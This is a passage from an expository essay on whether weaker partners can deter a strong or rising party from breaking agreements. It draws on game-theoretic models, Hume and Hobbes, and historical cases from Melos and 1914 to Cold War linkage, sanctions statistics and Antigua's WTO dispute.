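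This method works less well against a strong party. If the defector would lose only 30 from a war, the risk would have to exceed 13 per cent to change its behaviour, but the victim would not accept a risk above 10 per cent. The risk also has to be real, so if the two sides went through 20 such crises, each with a 5 per cent risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 64 per cent.

Automatic threats can also be carried out by accident. A warning system sensitive enough to catch every attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a falling satellite. American bombers in the Cold War therefore flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely, but it meant that retaliation again depended on a person's decision.

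Whether automation is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of failure would occur and how much harm it would do. Suppose that without an automatic device, a breach that does the victim 10 units of harm would happen in one year in 50, for an expected loss of 0.2 units a year. A device that prevented every breach but went off by mistake in one year in 200, doing 100 units of harm, would raise the expected loss to 0.5, so the victim would be better off tolerating the occasional breach. Keeping the device secret is worse still. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device but hasn't yet told the Americans, so the device is dangerous without deterring them.

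### Nothing left to lose

A chain of penalties that is certain and total can also make an agent more dangerous once it has begun to defect. Stigler (1970) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed an assault has no reason to stop short of murder. He called the missing incentive *marginal deterrence*, meaning the additional penalty that discourages a worse offence. Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* traces the idea at least to the eighteenth-century criminologist Cesare Beccaria. More had warned in *Utopia* (1516) that hanging thieves encouraged them to kill their victims.

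Stigler concludes that the expected penalty should rise with the gain, so that no offender profits by going further. An all-or-nothing cascade doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a party has three agreements and would gain 4 by breaking either of the last two. Its partners can arrange for any breach to end all three agreements, a loss of 18 to the party, or they can impose a loss of 6 for each agreement it breaks.

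| What the party would gain by breaking the first agreement | If any breach costs it 18 | If each breach costs it 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 | It keeps all three | It keeps all three |
| Between 6 and 10 | It keeps all three | It breaks the first |
| More than 10 | It breaks all three | It breaks the first |
| It has already broken the first by accident | It breaks the other two | It keeps the other two |

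As with the linked agreements A and B, the all-or-nothing chain prevents more first breaches but does more damage when it fails. Graduated losses also make small breaches harder to get away with, because a threat of a small penalty for each one would be easier to believe. Slantchev describes *salami tactics*, in which an opponent advances in steps too small to provoke the threatened response. In his hypothetical example, the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order, and NATO never considers any single step worth a nuclear war.

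Deterrence also weakens when a party expects to suffer the chain of harms whether or not it breaks an agreement. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its partners will turn on it anyway, a breach adds only the remaining 40 per cent, so a threatened loss of 18 deters no more than a loss of 7.2. Stigler similarly argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the difference between the prospects of the innocent and the guilty. Partners who threaten a strong party with ruin therefore also need to convince it that they will leave it alone if it keeps its agreements.

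## What strength changes

A party that is certain a breach will harm it badly may still go ahead if it stands to gain more than it loses. Strength matters to the extent that it changes which is larger, the gain or the loss. Being able to survive a loss that would ruin a weaker party doesn't by itself make a strong party willing to accept that loss for a smaller gain. A billionaire could easily survive losing a million dollars but still wouldn't give up that much to gain half a million.

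In the example of the linked agreements A and B, wealth alone never makes it worthwhile to break both. With a discount factor of 0.9, breaking them gains a party 16 now and costs it 2 per round, which has a present value of 18. Suppose one party has an income of 20 per round and another has 1,000, both spend their income as it arrives, and the welfare of each rises with the logarithm of its spending. The loss of welfare is about 61 per cent larger than the gain for the poorer party, because falling from 20 to 18 hurts badly, and about 14 per cent larger for the richer party. The richer party feels the loss less, but it also benefits less from the gain. However rich it becomes, the ratio of loss to gain never falls below 18 to 16.

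Whether a party minds losing its partners depends on what it wants and what it could get elsewhere. A party that does not value what its partners supply loses nothing when they withdraw, even if it is poor.

### How strength changes each term

The partners' threat fails if strength can bring the expected loss below 16, or raise the gain above 18.

A party can lower the loss most simply by replacing what its partners supplied. It might build its own factories, find new suppliers, or insure itself, as a defaulting government can by saving abroad. If it can make up a share s of the loss, it still loses (1 − s) × 18, which is less than 16 once s exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

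Strength can also make the cascade less likely. A strong party may be able to hide the breach, blame it on somebody else, or frighten or bribe its partners into carrying on. Selective defection also lowers the chance of a cascade, since it leaves the other partners little reason to react. If the cascade follows with probability q, the expected loss is q × 18, so deterrence fails once q is below about 0.89.

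A third possibility is that the party will soon outgrow its partners. Suppose each round brings a chance h that it stops needing them, after which their withdrawal would cause it no loss. The loss of 2 in the next round then counts with probability 1 − h, the loss in the round after with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The party behaves as if its discount factor were 0.9 × (1 − h). The total loss falls to 16 when this factor is 8/9, which makes h about 1.2 per cent. The threat already fails at that rate, even though the party expects to depend on its partners for roughly 80 more rounds.

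The thresholds are tight because the margin was only 2 to begin with. Agreement B alone, with a gain of 4 and a loss of 9, can withstand much more:

| How strength weakens the threat | A and B linked: the threat fails if | B alone: the threat fails if |
|---|---|---|
| There is more to gain from the breach | the gain exceeds 18 | the gain exceeds 9 |
| The party can replace part of the loss | it replaces more than 11% | it replaces more than 56% |
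| The cascade may not follow | its probability is below 89% | its probability is below 44% |
| The party may stop needing its partners | the chance per round exceeds 1.2% | the chance per round exceeds 11% |
| The party can outlast its partners | they give up within 20 rounds | they give up within 5 rounds |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such quantities for a real agent. The margin matters more than the size of the penalty. Linking A to B doubled the penalty but used up most of B's surplus, so a smaller change in the party's circumstances would break the pair than would have broken B alone.

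Several small advantages can also combine to make the party break its agreements, even if none would be enough alone. Suppose the party can replace 5 per cent of the loss, believes there is a 5 per cent chance that no cascade will follow, and has a 0.5 per cent chance per round of becoming independent. Each advantage is less than half its threshold. Together they reduce the expected loss to about 15.5, and the party breaks both agreements.

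Staying power, by contrast, raises the discount factor, which makes a party that still depends on others easier to deter. At a discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 2 per round has a present value of 38, and the party would have to replace about 58 per cent of that before it gained from the breach.

### When the breach removes the punishers

In the cases so far, the partners survive the breach and can react to it. If the breach destroys them or leaves them unable to act, the usual remedy of a longer future does not deter it.

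Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation might deter an attack the victim would survive, but a dead victim can't retaliate, however many future dealings the two would otherwise have had.

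States face this problem when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two states share territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything. A surprise attack is then worth 60 to either state. An agreement would have to give each state 60 to keep both from attacking, but there is only 100 to divide. If striking first gave only a 55 per cent chance of winning, an attack would be worth 45, and an equal split would hold. Fearon distinguishes this from technology that merely makes attacking cheaper, which narrows the range of possible bargains without creating the same problem. Technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely may even discourage war, because states that care most about survival would have more to fear from fighting.

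Hobbes accepted that his argument for keeping covenants had a limit of this kind. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he says that people gave up their natural right to rule over everyone else because none of them could secure it by force. Anyone with irresistible power would have had no reason to give up that right. Hobbes attributes such power only to God, and derives God's right to rule from it. His reply to the Foole therefore assumes that no party to the covenant has irresistible power, and doesn't show that a party who did would be foolish to break it.

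David Hume considered the same limit in section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. Hume thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking, and they would keep their possessions only with our permission. He argues that justice exists because it is useful to people who need each other's restraint, and we would not need theirs.

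Hume thought this was plainly our situation with animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over the people he called "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to abandon humanity as well as justice. He also wrote that men acting together have the physical strength to keep women in subjection, but that women can usually break up this alliance and share in the rights of society. So a group that can't resist may still be safe if the strong are divided, or if some of them have their own reasons to protect it.

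Hume's creatures cannot punish the strong, and they also supply nothing the strong would miss. These conditions are separate, because removing the punishers prevents the losses they would have chosen to impose but not the losses that follow from their absence. An owner who kills his workers need not fear a strike, but he loses their work. In the running example, a party whose breach destroyed its partners would still lose 2 per round unless it could take over whatever they produced.

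Partners' power to punish a strong party can give it a reason to attack them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a state that has to pay for the forces that deter an attack on it. The state may prefer to fight if maintaining those forces forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose a strong party spends 3 per round protecting itself against its partners, beginning next round. At a discount factor of 0.9, that spending has a present value of 27. If the strong party could destroy its partners' power to hurt it at an expected cost of 20, it would gain 7. Partners who increase their threat may therefore make such an attack more attractive, even as they deter some other breaches.

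A weak party can sometimes make overpowering it more harmful to the attacker. Fearon notes that a small state or group may fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, and gives Finland and the Chechens as examples. The weak party can make this threat without being able to win, but it must be able to hurt the attacker, which Hume's creatures could not do.

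### Promises by a party that is growing stronger

An agent's strength can cause trouble even before it is overwhelming, because its partners may fear what the agent will do once it has grown stronger.

Growth in one party's strength need not matter much if the parties can revise their agreement. In Powell's basic model, two states divide a territory and either can fight for all of it. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the first state holds 30 of it and has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. War is then worth 40 to the first state, 10 more than it holds. The second state can satisfy it by conceding 10, and is left with 60. If the second state fought instead, it would expect only 40. The 20 it would lose by fighting is the value the war would destroy. However strong the first state is, the second does better to concede what the first could expect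 to gain from war than to fight, as long as the concession settles the dispute.

Deterrence can fail against a strong party even if that party never openly breaks an agreement. Its partners may give it better terms when it could gain by breaking the old ones, so a record without breaches may show only that the weaker side kept giving way.

When one state is about to grow stronger, a concession no longer settles the dispute. Suppose the territory yields 10 per round, so that at a discount factor of 0.9 permanent possession is still worth 100, counting the current round. The states are evenly matched today, but from the next round the first would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. The first state offers to share the territory equally forever, which would be worth 50 to each state, while a war today would be worth only 40 to each.

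The first state would not keep this promise. In the next round it could get 72 by fighting, so it would demand at least that much, leaving the second state at most 28. Even if the first state gave up the whole yield of the current round, the second would get 10 now and at most 28 in the next round, worth 35.2 today in total. The second state does better to fight today, while it still has an even chance. Both states know everything about each other and would prefer an equal split, but the first state cannot credibly promise restraint once it is stronger.

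The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the first state's chance of winning rises by five percentage points per round, and takes eight rounds to reach 90 per cent. After the first round of waiting, the second state could still get 36 by fighting, which is worth 32.4 today. The first state can make up the remaining 7.6 from the current yield and make smaller transfers in later rounds, so there is no war. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the shared cause of preventive wars against a rising state, pre-emptive strikes, and wars over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

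If the weaker side can't fight, the same reasoning may lead it to stop trading with the rising party or lending to it while that would still slow its growth. The rising party could try to prevent this by growing more slowly or by paying its partners in advance. It can't prevent it just by claiming good intentions, since it would have reason to claim them whatever it planned.

Good behaviour while the party grows stronger does not prove much either. The 1.2 per cent threshold assumed that the party had to take its gain of 16 now or never. If it could still take the gain after it no longer needed its partners, it would often do better to wait. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance per round of becoming independent. Keeping the agreements until then gives it 2 per round and then 16, which is worth about 16.8 today. This is more than the 16 it would gain by breaking them now, so it keeps its word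 for now. Waiting remains better for any chance up to about 11 per cent per round. The partners see perfect compliance until the party turns on them, and the trust it earns by complying makes it easier to do so.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the models of Fearon and Powell imply such patience, since a rising state has an interest in keeping the peace so that its relative power can increase. They object that weak and rising states have nevertheless gone to war in important cases, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. These cases are a reason not to treat a rising party's restraint as certain, but they don't make that restraint better evidence of what the party will do later.

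### Threats in the other direction

A strong party can also threaten the partners who might punish it. In the earlier example, a boycott needed eight of ten partners, and the eighth gained 2 by joining. If the strong party can impose a further loss of 3 on anyone who joins, even the eighth partner would lose 1 by joining. The strong party might be unable to punish eight partners at once, but it can easily punish the first one or two, and the boycott never starts if nobody is willing to go first.

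*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states become able to make threats of this kind. Many international networks run through a few *hubs*, such as SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers between countries. Hubs grow because new users prefer to join where most others already are. Businesses built them for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which the paper calls the *panopticon effect*, and can cut others off from it, the *chokepoint effect*.

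Both effects weaken a cascade. Monitoring can show the strong party that its partners are preparing to withdraw, early enough for it to threaten them separately. Control of a chokepoint lets it punish heavily those who ignore the threats. In 2018, the United States left the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some of which might have had no presence in the United States. Its European allies protested, but their companies now faced penalties for continuing to do the business that the agreement had intended.

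Leaving a hub, like joining an embargo, is hard because it requires coordination. A bank that moves to a rival system gains little unless many others move too. Farrell and Newman think that in the short to medium term, these networks resist dissatisfied users' efforts to coordinate.

A government can use its control of a hub against others only if its laws allow it to. The United States and its allies could monitor financial messages and cut users off, provided they agreed. The United States could also monitor internet traffic on a vast scale, but it had no comparable legal means of forcing its companies to shut others out. Markets with many suppliers, such as the international oil market, have no single point of control. A state's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it can threaten its partners.

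Threats through several relationships can be stronger still. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a *hegemon*, a country that can coordinate threats across many suppliers. In the model, a firm receives goods before paying for them and may steal them instead. Ordinarily, a supplier cuts off only a firm that has stolen from it. The hegemon can arrange a joint threat, so that a firm that steals from one supplier loses them all.

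The mathematics of linked agreements still applies, but a third party, the hegemon, now profits from the link. Suppose a firm could deal with two suppliers under agreements A and B. Without a link, the supplier in A won't trust the firm, so the firm has only agreement B, worth 1 per round. If the hegemon links the two agreements, both suppliers can trust the firm, which now gets 2 per round. The hegemon can ask for something in return, perhaps a fee or a promise to stop dealing with a rival.

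The hegemon can demand only so much. Suppose it charges a fee of 0.2 per round. A firm that steals from both suppliers gains 16.2, including the fee it skips, and loses future business worth 1.8 per round after the fee, which also comes to 16.2. Any higher fee would make stealing worthwhile. The firm pays because 1.8 is more than the 1 it would get without the hegemon. Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon is never worse off for linking every threat it can. In their model, a link can't make a sound agreement fail, because suppliers know exactly how tempted a firm is and refuse any order it would steal.

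A hegemon can use its power to gain more power. Each target considers only how much the hegemon's demand would hurt it, while the hegemon counts the effects on everyone else. The United States, for example, pressed European governments and firms to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. If such technology is more useful when more people adopt it, each European firm that complies also makes Huawei's equipment less attractive to firms that the United States can't pressure. A hegemon can similarly press foreign firms to rely more on its banks, which makes it harder for any one of them to refuse the next demand. In terms of the deterrence condition, the hegemon is worsening its partners' outside options, so they would lose more by withdrawing from it.

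These threats are weaker when partners can turn to a competing power. In *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (2025), Meyer and Wesseler model two hegemons that try to win over third countries with payments and economic threats. Using Cold War data, they find that both tools bring countries into political alignment but are expensive. A party that must keep paying for its partners' loyalty has more reason to worry about losing it. But competition doesn't reliably make anyone keep agreements, because it can also lead a hegemon to overlook a breach by a partner it doesn't want to lose.

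### The strong party's stake in the order

A dominant party may have more to lose than anyone else from a general breakdown. Suppose a breach reduced trust so much that all trade fell by a fifth. A party that gains 10 per round from trade would lose 2 per round, or 18 in present value. A party that gains 1 per round would lose only 1.8. If either could gain 16 by cheating, the expected loss would deter the large party but not the small one, even though the small one depends on trade just as much for its size.

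This loss comes from damage to the system itself, so the strong party can't escape it by intimidating those who might punish it. The strong party can also lose power, because a state can use a hub against others only while they continue to use it. Farrell and Newman expect that the more a state exploits its position, the more others will look for ways round it. When the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips. In 2014, as Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that America was "cutting the branch they are sitting on". He had obvious reasons to say so, but Farrell and Newman describe the same danger. They think the greatest risk is losing America's European allies, who control important hubs themselves or could credibly build alternatives.

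Whether this deters a strong party depends partly on how quickly the damage arrives. If the loss of 2 per round started two rounds later than in the example, its present value would fall from 18 to 14.6, which is less than the gain of 16. Networks that are hard to leave protect a dominant party from an immediate reaction. That party may then ignore the slow weakening of its position, particularly if its leaders expect to be out of office before the effects appear. The other parties would need a way to show early that they had begun to leave.

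The strong party also has a selfish interest only in its own share of the benefits an order produces. This is why Clayton and colleagues find that their hegemon both adds and destroys value. It makes agreements enforceable that would otherwise fail, but it also distorts the world economy in its own favour. It would want to preserve the arrangements its power depends on, which may not be the ones that protect its weaker partners.

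A strong party may also care about a reputation for toughness. Fearon notes that a government may choose a war with heavy losses over a concession in one dispute if the concession would lead other states to think it has too much to lose from using force. Some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. If observers treat a broken promise as a sign of strength, concern for reputation could make a party more likely to break its promises.

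### Experiments with unequal punishers

Laboratory studies have tested one part of this theory, the power to punish others for defecting. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), participants contributed to a common fund that benefited the whole group. They could then pay to reduce one another's earnings, but some players could remove more than others for the same payment.

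Groups whose members had unequal power to punish cooperated about as much as groups whose members had equal power, after adjusting for the average effectiveness of punishment. Stronger players contributed about as much as weaker ones, but punished more and earned more. Unequal power to punish therefore need not destroy cooperation, although it can affect who profits from it.

Results from pairs were less favourable to punishment. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, matched strong players with weak ones in a repeated game. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate. The researchers suggested that strong punishers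 might do better in larger groups.

In both experiments, the strong players could hurt others more, but they still needed the others' cooperation to earn as much as possible. They could not grow until they no longer needed a partner, or remove a partner from the game. The results are therefore better evidence about a strong party that remains dependent than about one that is becoming independent, though the theory gives more reason to worry about the latter.

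## The record with powerful states

The strong players in those experiments still needed the others, but a powerful state may not. Several times, a weaker party or a coalition has warned such a state that one act would set off losses far larger than the gain.

### Athens and Melos

In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet to the small Aegean island of Melos and demanded that it submit. The Melians were colonists from Sparta who had refused to join the Athenian empire. They had stayed neutral until Athens laid waste to their land, according to Red Sails' *The Melian Dialogue*. Athens had no treaty with Melos to break, but it violated a looser expectation that great powers leave neutrals alone.

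In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice, so the Melians appeal to Athens' own interest. They argue that every neutral state will look at Melos and conclude that Athens will one day attack it too. Athens would then strengthen its existing enemies and make new ones. The Melians also expect Sparta to rescue them, because it would lose the confidence of its friends if it abandoned its own colonists.

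The Athenians reply that the neutrals on the mainland are free and in no hurry to take precautions against Athens. They say they are more afraid of islanders and of their own resentful subjects, who would take Melian independence as a sign that Athens was weak. Attacking might turn neutrals against Athens, but holding back might encourage revolts in the empire that supplied its money and ships, and Athens judged the revolts more dangerous. Sparta sent no help, and the Melians surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

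The neutrals did turn against Athens, but only three years later, after it lost an entire expedition in Sicily in 413 BC. Thucydides reports that states that had stayed out of the war volunteered to join it because they thought Athens would have attacked them next if it had won in Sicily. The Melians had predicted this fear, but the neutrals acted on it only once Athens looked beatable. Thucydides doesn't mention Melos here, so the massacre may have contributed little. He also composed the speeches in his history partly from his own sense of what the occasion called for, so the dialogue is weak evidence of what the Athenian commanders believed.

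### Interdependence before 1914

In *The Great Illusion*, the English journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest had become self-defeating even if nobody punished it. Much of a modern country's wealth consists of credit and contracts. An invader who confiscated it would destroy the confidence it rested on, and the collapse would spread to the invader's own economy because banks and traders in different countries depended on one another. Angell's synopsis, which Standard Ebooks reproduces, compares annexing a territory to the City of London annexing Hertfordshire, which would not make Londoners richer. It adds that Swiss merchants, with no military power behind them, were outselling English merchants in British colonies.

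In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, although Prussia had joined in guaranteeing Belgian neutrality by treaty in 1839. Britain, Germany's largest export market, declared war. The prospect of economic losses deterred neither government. The stock exchanges in London and New York soon closed for months, and the British navy cut off most of Germany's overseas trade. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, later recalled that the governor of the Bank of England had begged him to keep the country out of the war.

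Angell had claimed that war was futile, not that it was impossible, so the outbreak of war in 1914 did not refute him, though many people have thought it did. The war did not show that conquest paid, either. Even Jones (1915), a critic of Angell, argued in *The Economics of War and Conquest* only that conquest might bring some economic gain, and expected this gain to be considerably less than the cost of the war. But 1914 does count against the hope that governments will avoid a war because it is unprofitable. Germany's leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, and many of them expected a short war. Lost trade mattered little to them compared with their country's position as a great power.

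The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the British navy had also planned a deliberate cascade, using London's dominance of shipping, insurance and credit to make the German economy collapse quickly. In Lambert's account, the government approved the plan in August 1914 but soon backed away from it because it was damaging British business and angering the United States. Other historians dispute how far the plan went. If Lambert is right, the plan could not have deterred Germany, because Germany didn't know about it, and Britain was not willing to bear its share of the harm.

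### Trade and war in the statistics

A single war can't show how many others trade has prevented. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig looked for a general pattern in data on trade and military conflicts between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Conflict reduces trade, so in a simple comparison, low trade could look like a cause of conflict when it is an effect. They tried to avoid this error partly by using instrumental variables, which isolate differences in trade that the conflict did not produce.

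"Make Trade Not War?" (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but that a country was more likely to fight if it traded more with the rest of the world. A state with many trading partners loses less by attacking one of them, and may be able to replace some of the lost trade. Suppose a state gains $10 billion a year from trade. If all of this comes from one neighbour, a war with that neighbour puts the whole $10 billion at risk. If it comes equally from ten countries, a war with one of them threatens only $1 billion.

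This assumes that the other nine countries keep trading with the aggressor. If they all stopped, it would again lose 10. So global trade can make a large cascade possible while weakening the restraint between any two countries. The statistical result suggests that aggressors have usually been able to count on the others to keep trading with them, though it doesn't test this directly.

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks that the volume of trade matters less than what leaders expect to happen to it. In his theory, a state that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but has reason to fight while it still can if it expects its suppliers to cut it off. His *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) tests this on case histories of great-power crises and wars since 1790.

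Japan in 1941 is one of his main examples. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Instead of withdrawing, it attacked the United States in December and went on to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo didn't force Japan to attack, since it could have regained access to American oil by giving up much of what it had conquered, but it did take away a large part of what Japan would have lost by attacking.

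Joseph Nye calls the kind of restraint that Angell hoped for deterrence by *entanglement*. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), he distinguishes it from deterrence by punishment. When states are entangled, their interdependence means that a successful attack would also seriously harm the attacker, even if nobody retaliated or found out who was responsible. In Nye's example, Chinese officers wanted their government to sell some of its dollar reserves to punish the United States for supplying arms to Taiwan. China's central bank objected that the sale would hurt China as well, and the government decided against it.

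### Linkage in the Cold War

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union traded too little to be entangled. He and Henry Kissinger tried to change that by offering the Soviet Union trade, credit and lower tariffs, and expected it to behave moderately elsewhere to avoid losing them. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit certain nuclear weapons and signed the "Basic Principles", in which they promised mutual restraint.

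The Soviet Union nevertheless supported one side in the Angolan civil war in 1975, intervened in the war between Ethiopia and Somalia in 1977–78, and invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The United States considered these interventions breaches of the two countries' agreement. Soviet leaders could answer that the text was vague and that the Americans also sought advantage, for example by excluding the Soviet Union from the Egyptian-Israeli peace process.

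By the time of the Angolan war, the United States had few benefits to withdraw from the Soviet Union. In 1974 Congress had made lower tariffs conditional on freer Jewish emigration, and the Soviet Union had rejected the trade agreement on those terms. The Soviet Union still wanted American grain, but President Gerald Ford refused to stop the sales over Angola because he thought an embargo would hurt American farmers without changing Soviet policy. The United States also wanted arms control, so suspending it had a similar drawback. Under President Jimmy Carter, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to delay a second arms treaty over Soviet conduct in Ethiopia, but the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed linking the two.

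After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter finally imposed the threatened losses. He restricted grain and technology exports and asked the Senate to delay the arms treaty. The Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and other suppliers, and Ronald Reagan lifted the grain embargo in 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

Linkage may have worked better on a smaller matter. The Soviet Union let about 400 Jews emigrate in 1968 and nearly 35,000 in 1973, while Kissinger was raising the subject in private. Emigration fell after Congress made it a public condition. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want better relations at the time, including their quarrel with China, so linkage can't explain the whole increase.

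Brzezinski believed that a firm response in 1978 would have made the Soviet Union less adventurous afterwards. It's impossible to tell from the record whether he was right, because American governments never applied linkage consistently. Doing so was hard because each penalty also hurt some group of Americans, and Congress could use the reward to pursue a different goal.

### How often sanctions work

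The Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release covers 1950 to 2023, contains 1,547 cases of economic sanctions. The United States accounts for almost half of the active cases in most years and had sanctions in force against 113 countries in 2023, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*.

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott made the best-known early count of how often sanctions succeed. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target met the sender's goal and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9. *The Sanctions Dud*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that sanctions worked by this measure in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 34 per cent. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues,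 extended the analysis to 174 cases.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. In his view, force or the threat of it settled 18 of them, and in eight the target never made the demanded concession. He excluded six because they were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a government's political conduct, and considered the evidence on the remaining three too unclear. Elliott objected that his test gave sanctions no credit where they had worked alongside force. Pape defended his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

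| Count | What it covers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | 34% |
| Pape | The same cases, with stricter rules | about 4% |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | Stated goals of imposed sanctions | 35% fully met, about half at least partly |
| Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data | Threats as well as imposed sanctions | over half |

The Global Sanctions Data Base figures come from The New York Times (2022), which described an earlier release. The database's researchers compared stated goals with official statements about whether the sender had achieved them, and warned that this involves some subjective judgement. A government that wants to drop an unpopular policy may also declare victory.

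Pape's count most directly addresses whether economic losses alone can change a state's conduct, but it is probably too strict to measure how much such losses add to other pressure. Even in the count by Hufbauer and colleagues, most attempts failed. All these counts leave out some of the most important cases.

### Why the counts miss successful deterrence

A threat that works never has to be carried out, so it does not appear in a list of imposed sanctions. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break an agreement, and all of them know sanctions would follow. Sixty decide against it before anybody threatens them. The other 40 receive an explicit threat, and 20 back down. The sender then sanctions the remaining 20, and five eventually give way.

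A study of imposed sanctions would find five successes in 20 cases, or 25 per cent. A study that included explicit threats would find 25 successes in 40 cases, or about 63 per cent. But the threat of sanctions would have changed the conduct of 85 governments out of 100. Most governments that end up under sanctions had already decided they could bear them.

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset that covers threatened sanctions as well as imposed ones. According to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, states never imposed sanctions in almost half of the cases where they threatened them. Some of those threats succeeded, and others were bluffs. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets changed their policies in over half of all cases when threats are counted too. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* also cites a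 finding from these data that threats of severe costs are far more effective than milder ones.

TIES still leaves out the 60 governments in the example that gave up before anyone threatened them, because researchers could not easily tell them apart from governments that were never tempted. Felbermayr and colleagues think the implicit threats that deter such governments may work even better than explicit ones, which is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The rate in TIES also depends on what senders demanded. Only about a quarter of the cases concern security, and a government may give way in a trade dispute when it would not give up territory.

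The success rate for all sanctions is also poor evidence of whether weak states can restrain strong ones, because most sanctions are imposed by strong states on weaker ones. Felbermayr and colleagues find that a country is more likely to sanction another if its own economy is much larger. Before the 1970s the relationship ran slightly the other way, and they suspect that large countries then got what they wanted from small ones by threats alone. In the TIES data, 21 per cent of sanctions came from senders with less combined material strength than their target.

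### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an industry of gambling websites whose customers were mostly American. In 2003 it complained to the World Trade Organization about US laws that shut these websites out. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. They accepted that it could restrict remote gambling to protect public morals, but not while one of its laws appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States did not change its laws, and in 2007 a WTO panel found that it had failed to comply.

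Tariffs were useless to Antigua as a threat. It told the WTO that ending all trade with the United States would reduce American exports by less than 0.02 per cent. It asked instead for permission to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights, as Ecuador had done in its dispute with the European Union. Antigua put its losses at $3.44 billion a year, and the United States put them at $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million a year, or about seven cents per American.

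In January 2013 the WTO authorised Antigua to retaliate. American officials warned that what they called government-authorised piracy would discourage foreign investment in Antigua and undermine the chances of a settlement. Antigua did not retaliate, and ten years later it was still asking for a settlement.

The United States treated larger partners differently. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling, which meant it owed compensation to any WTO member the withdrawal affected. It reached agreements with the European Union, Japan and Canada by offering them better access to other American service markets. This resembles selective defection, since the partners most able to hurt the United States were compensated and had no reason to take Antigua's side.

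The threat had a legal basis but didn't change American policy, because the loss was tiny, no other country joined in, and Antigua had more to fear from carrying out the threat than the United States did. There was also no entanglement, because the American economy didn't need Antigua's websites. The United States doesn't ignore every WTO ruling, though. It lifted its steel tariffs in 2003, when the European Union threatened retaliation on a much larger scale.

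### Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

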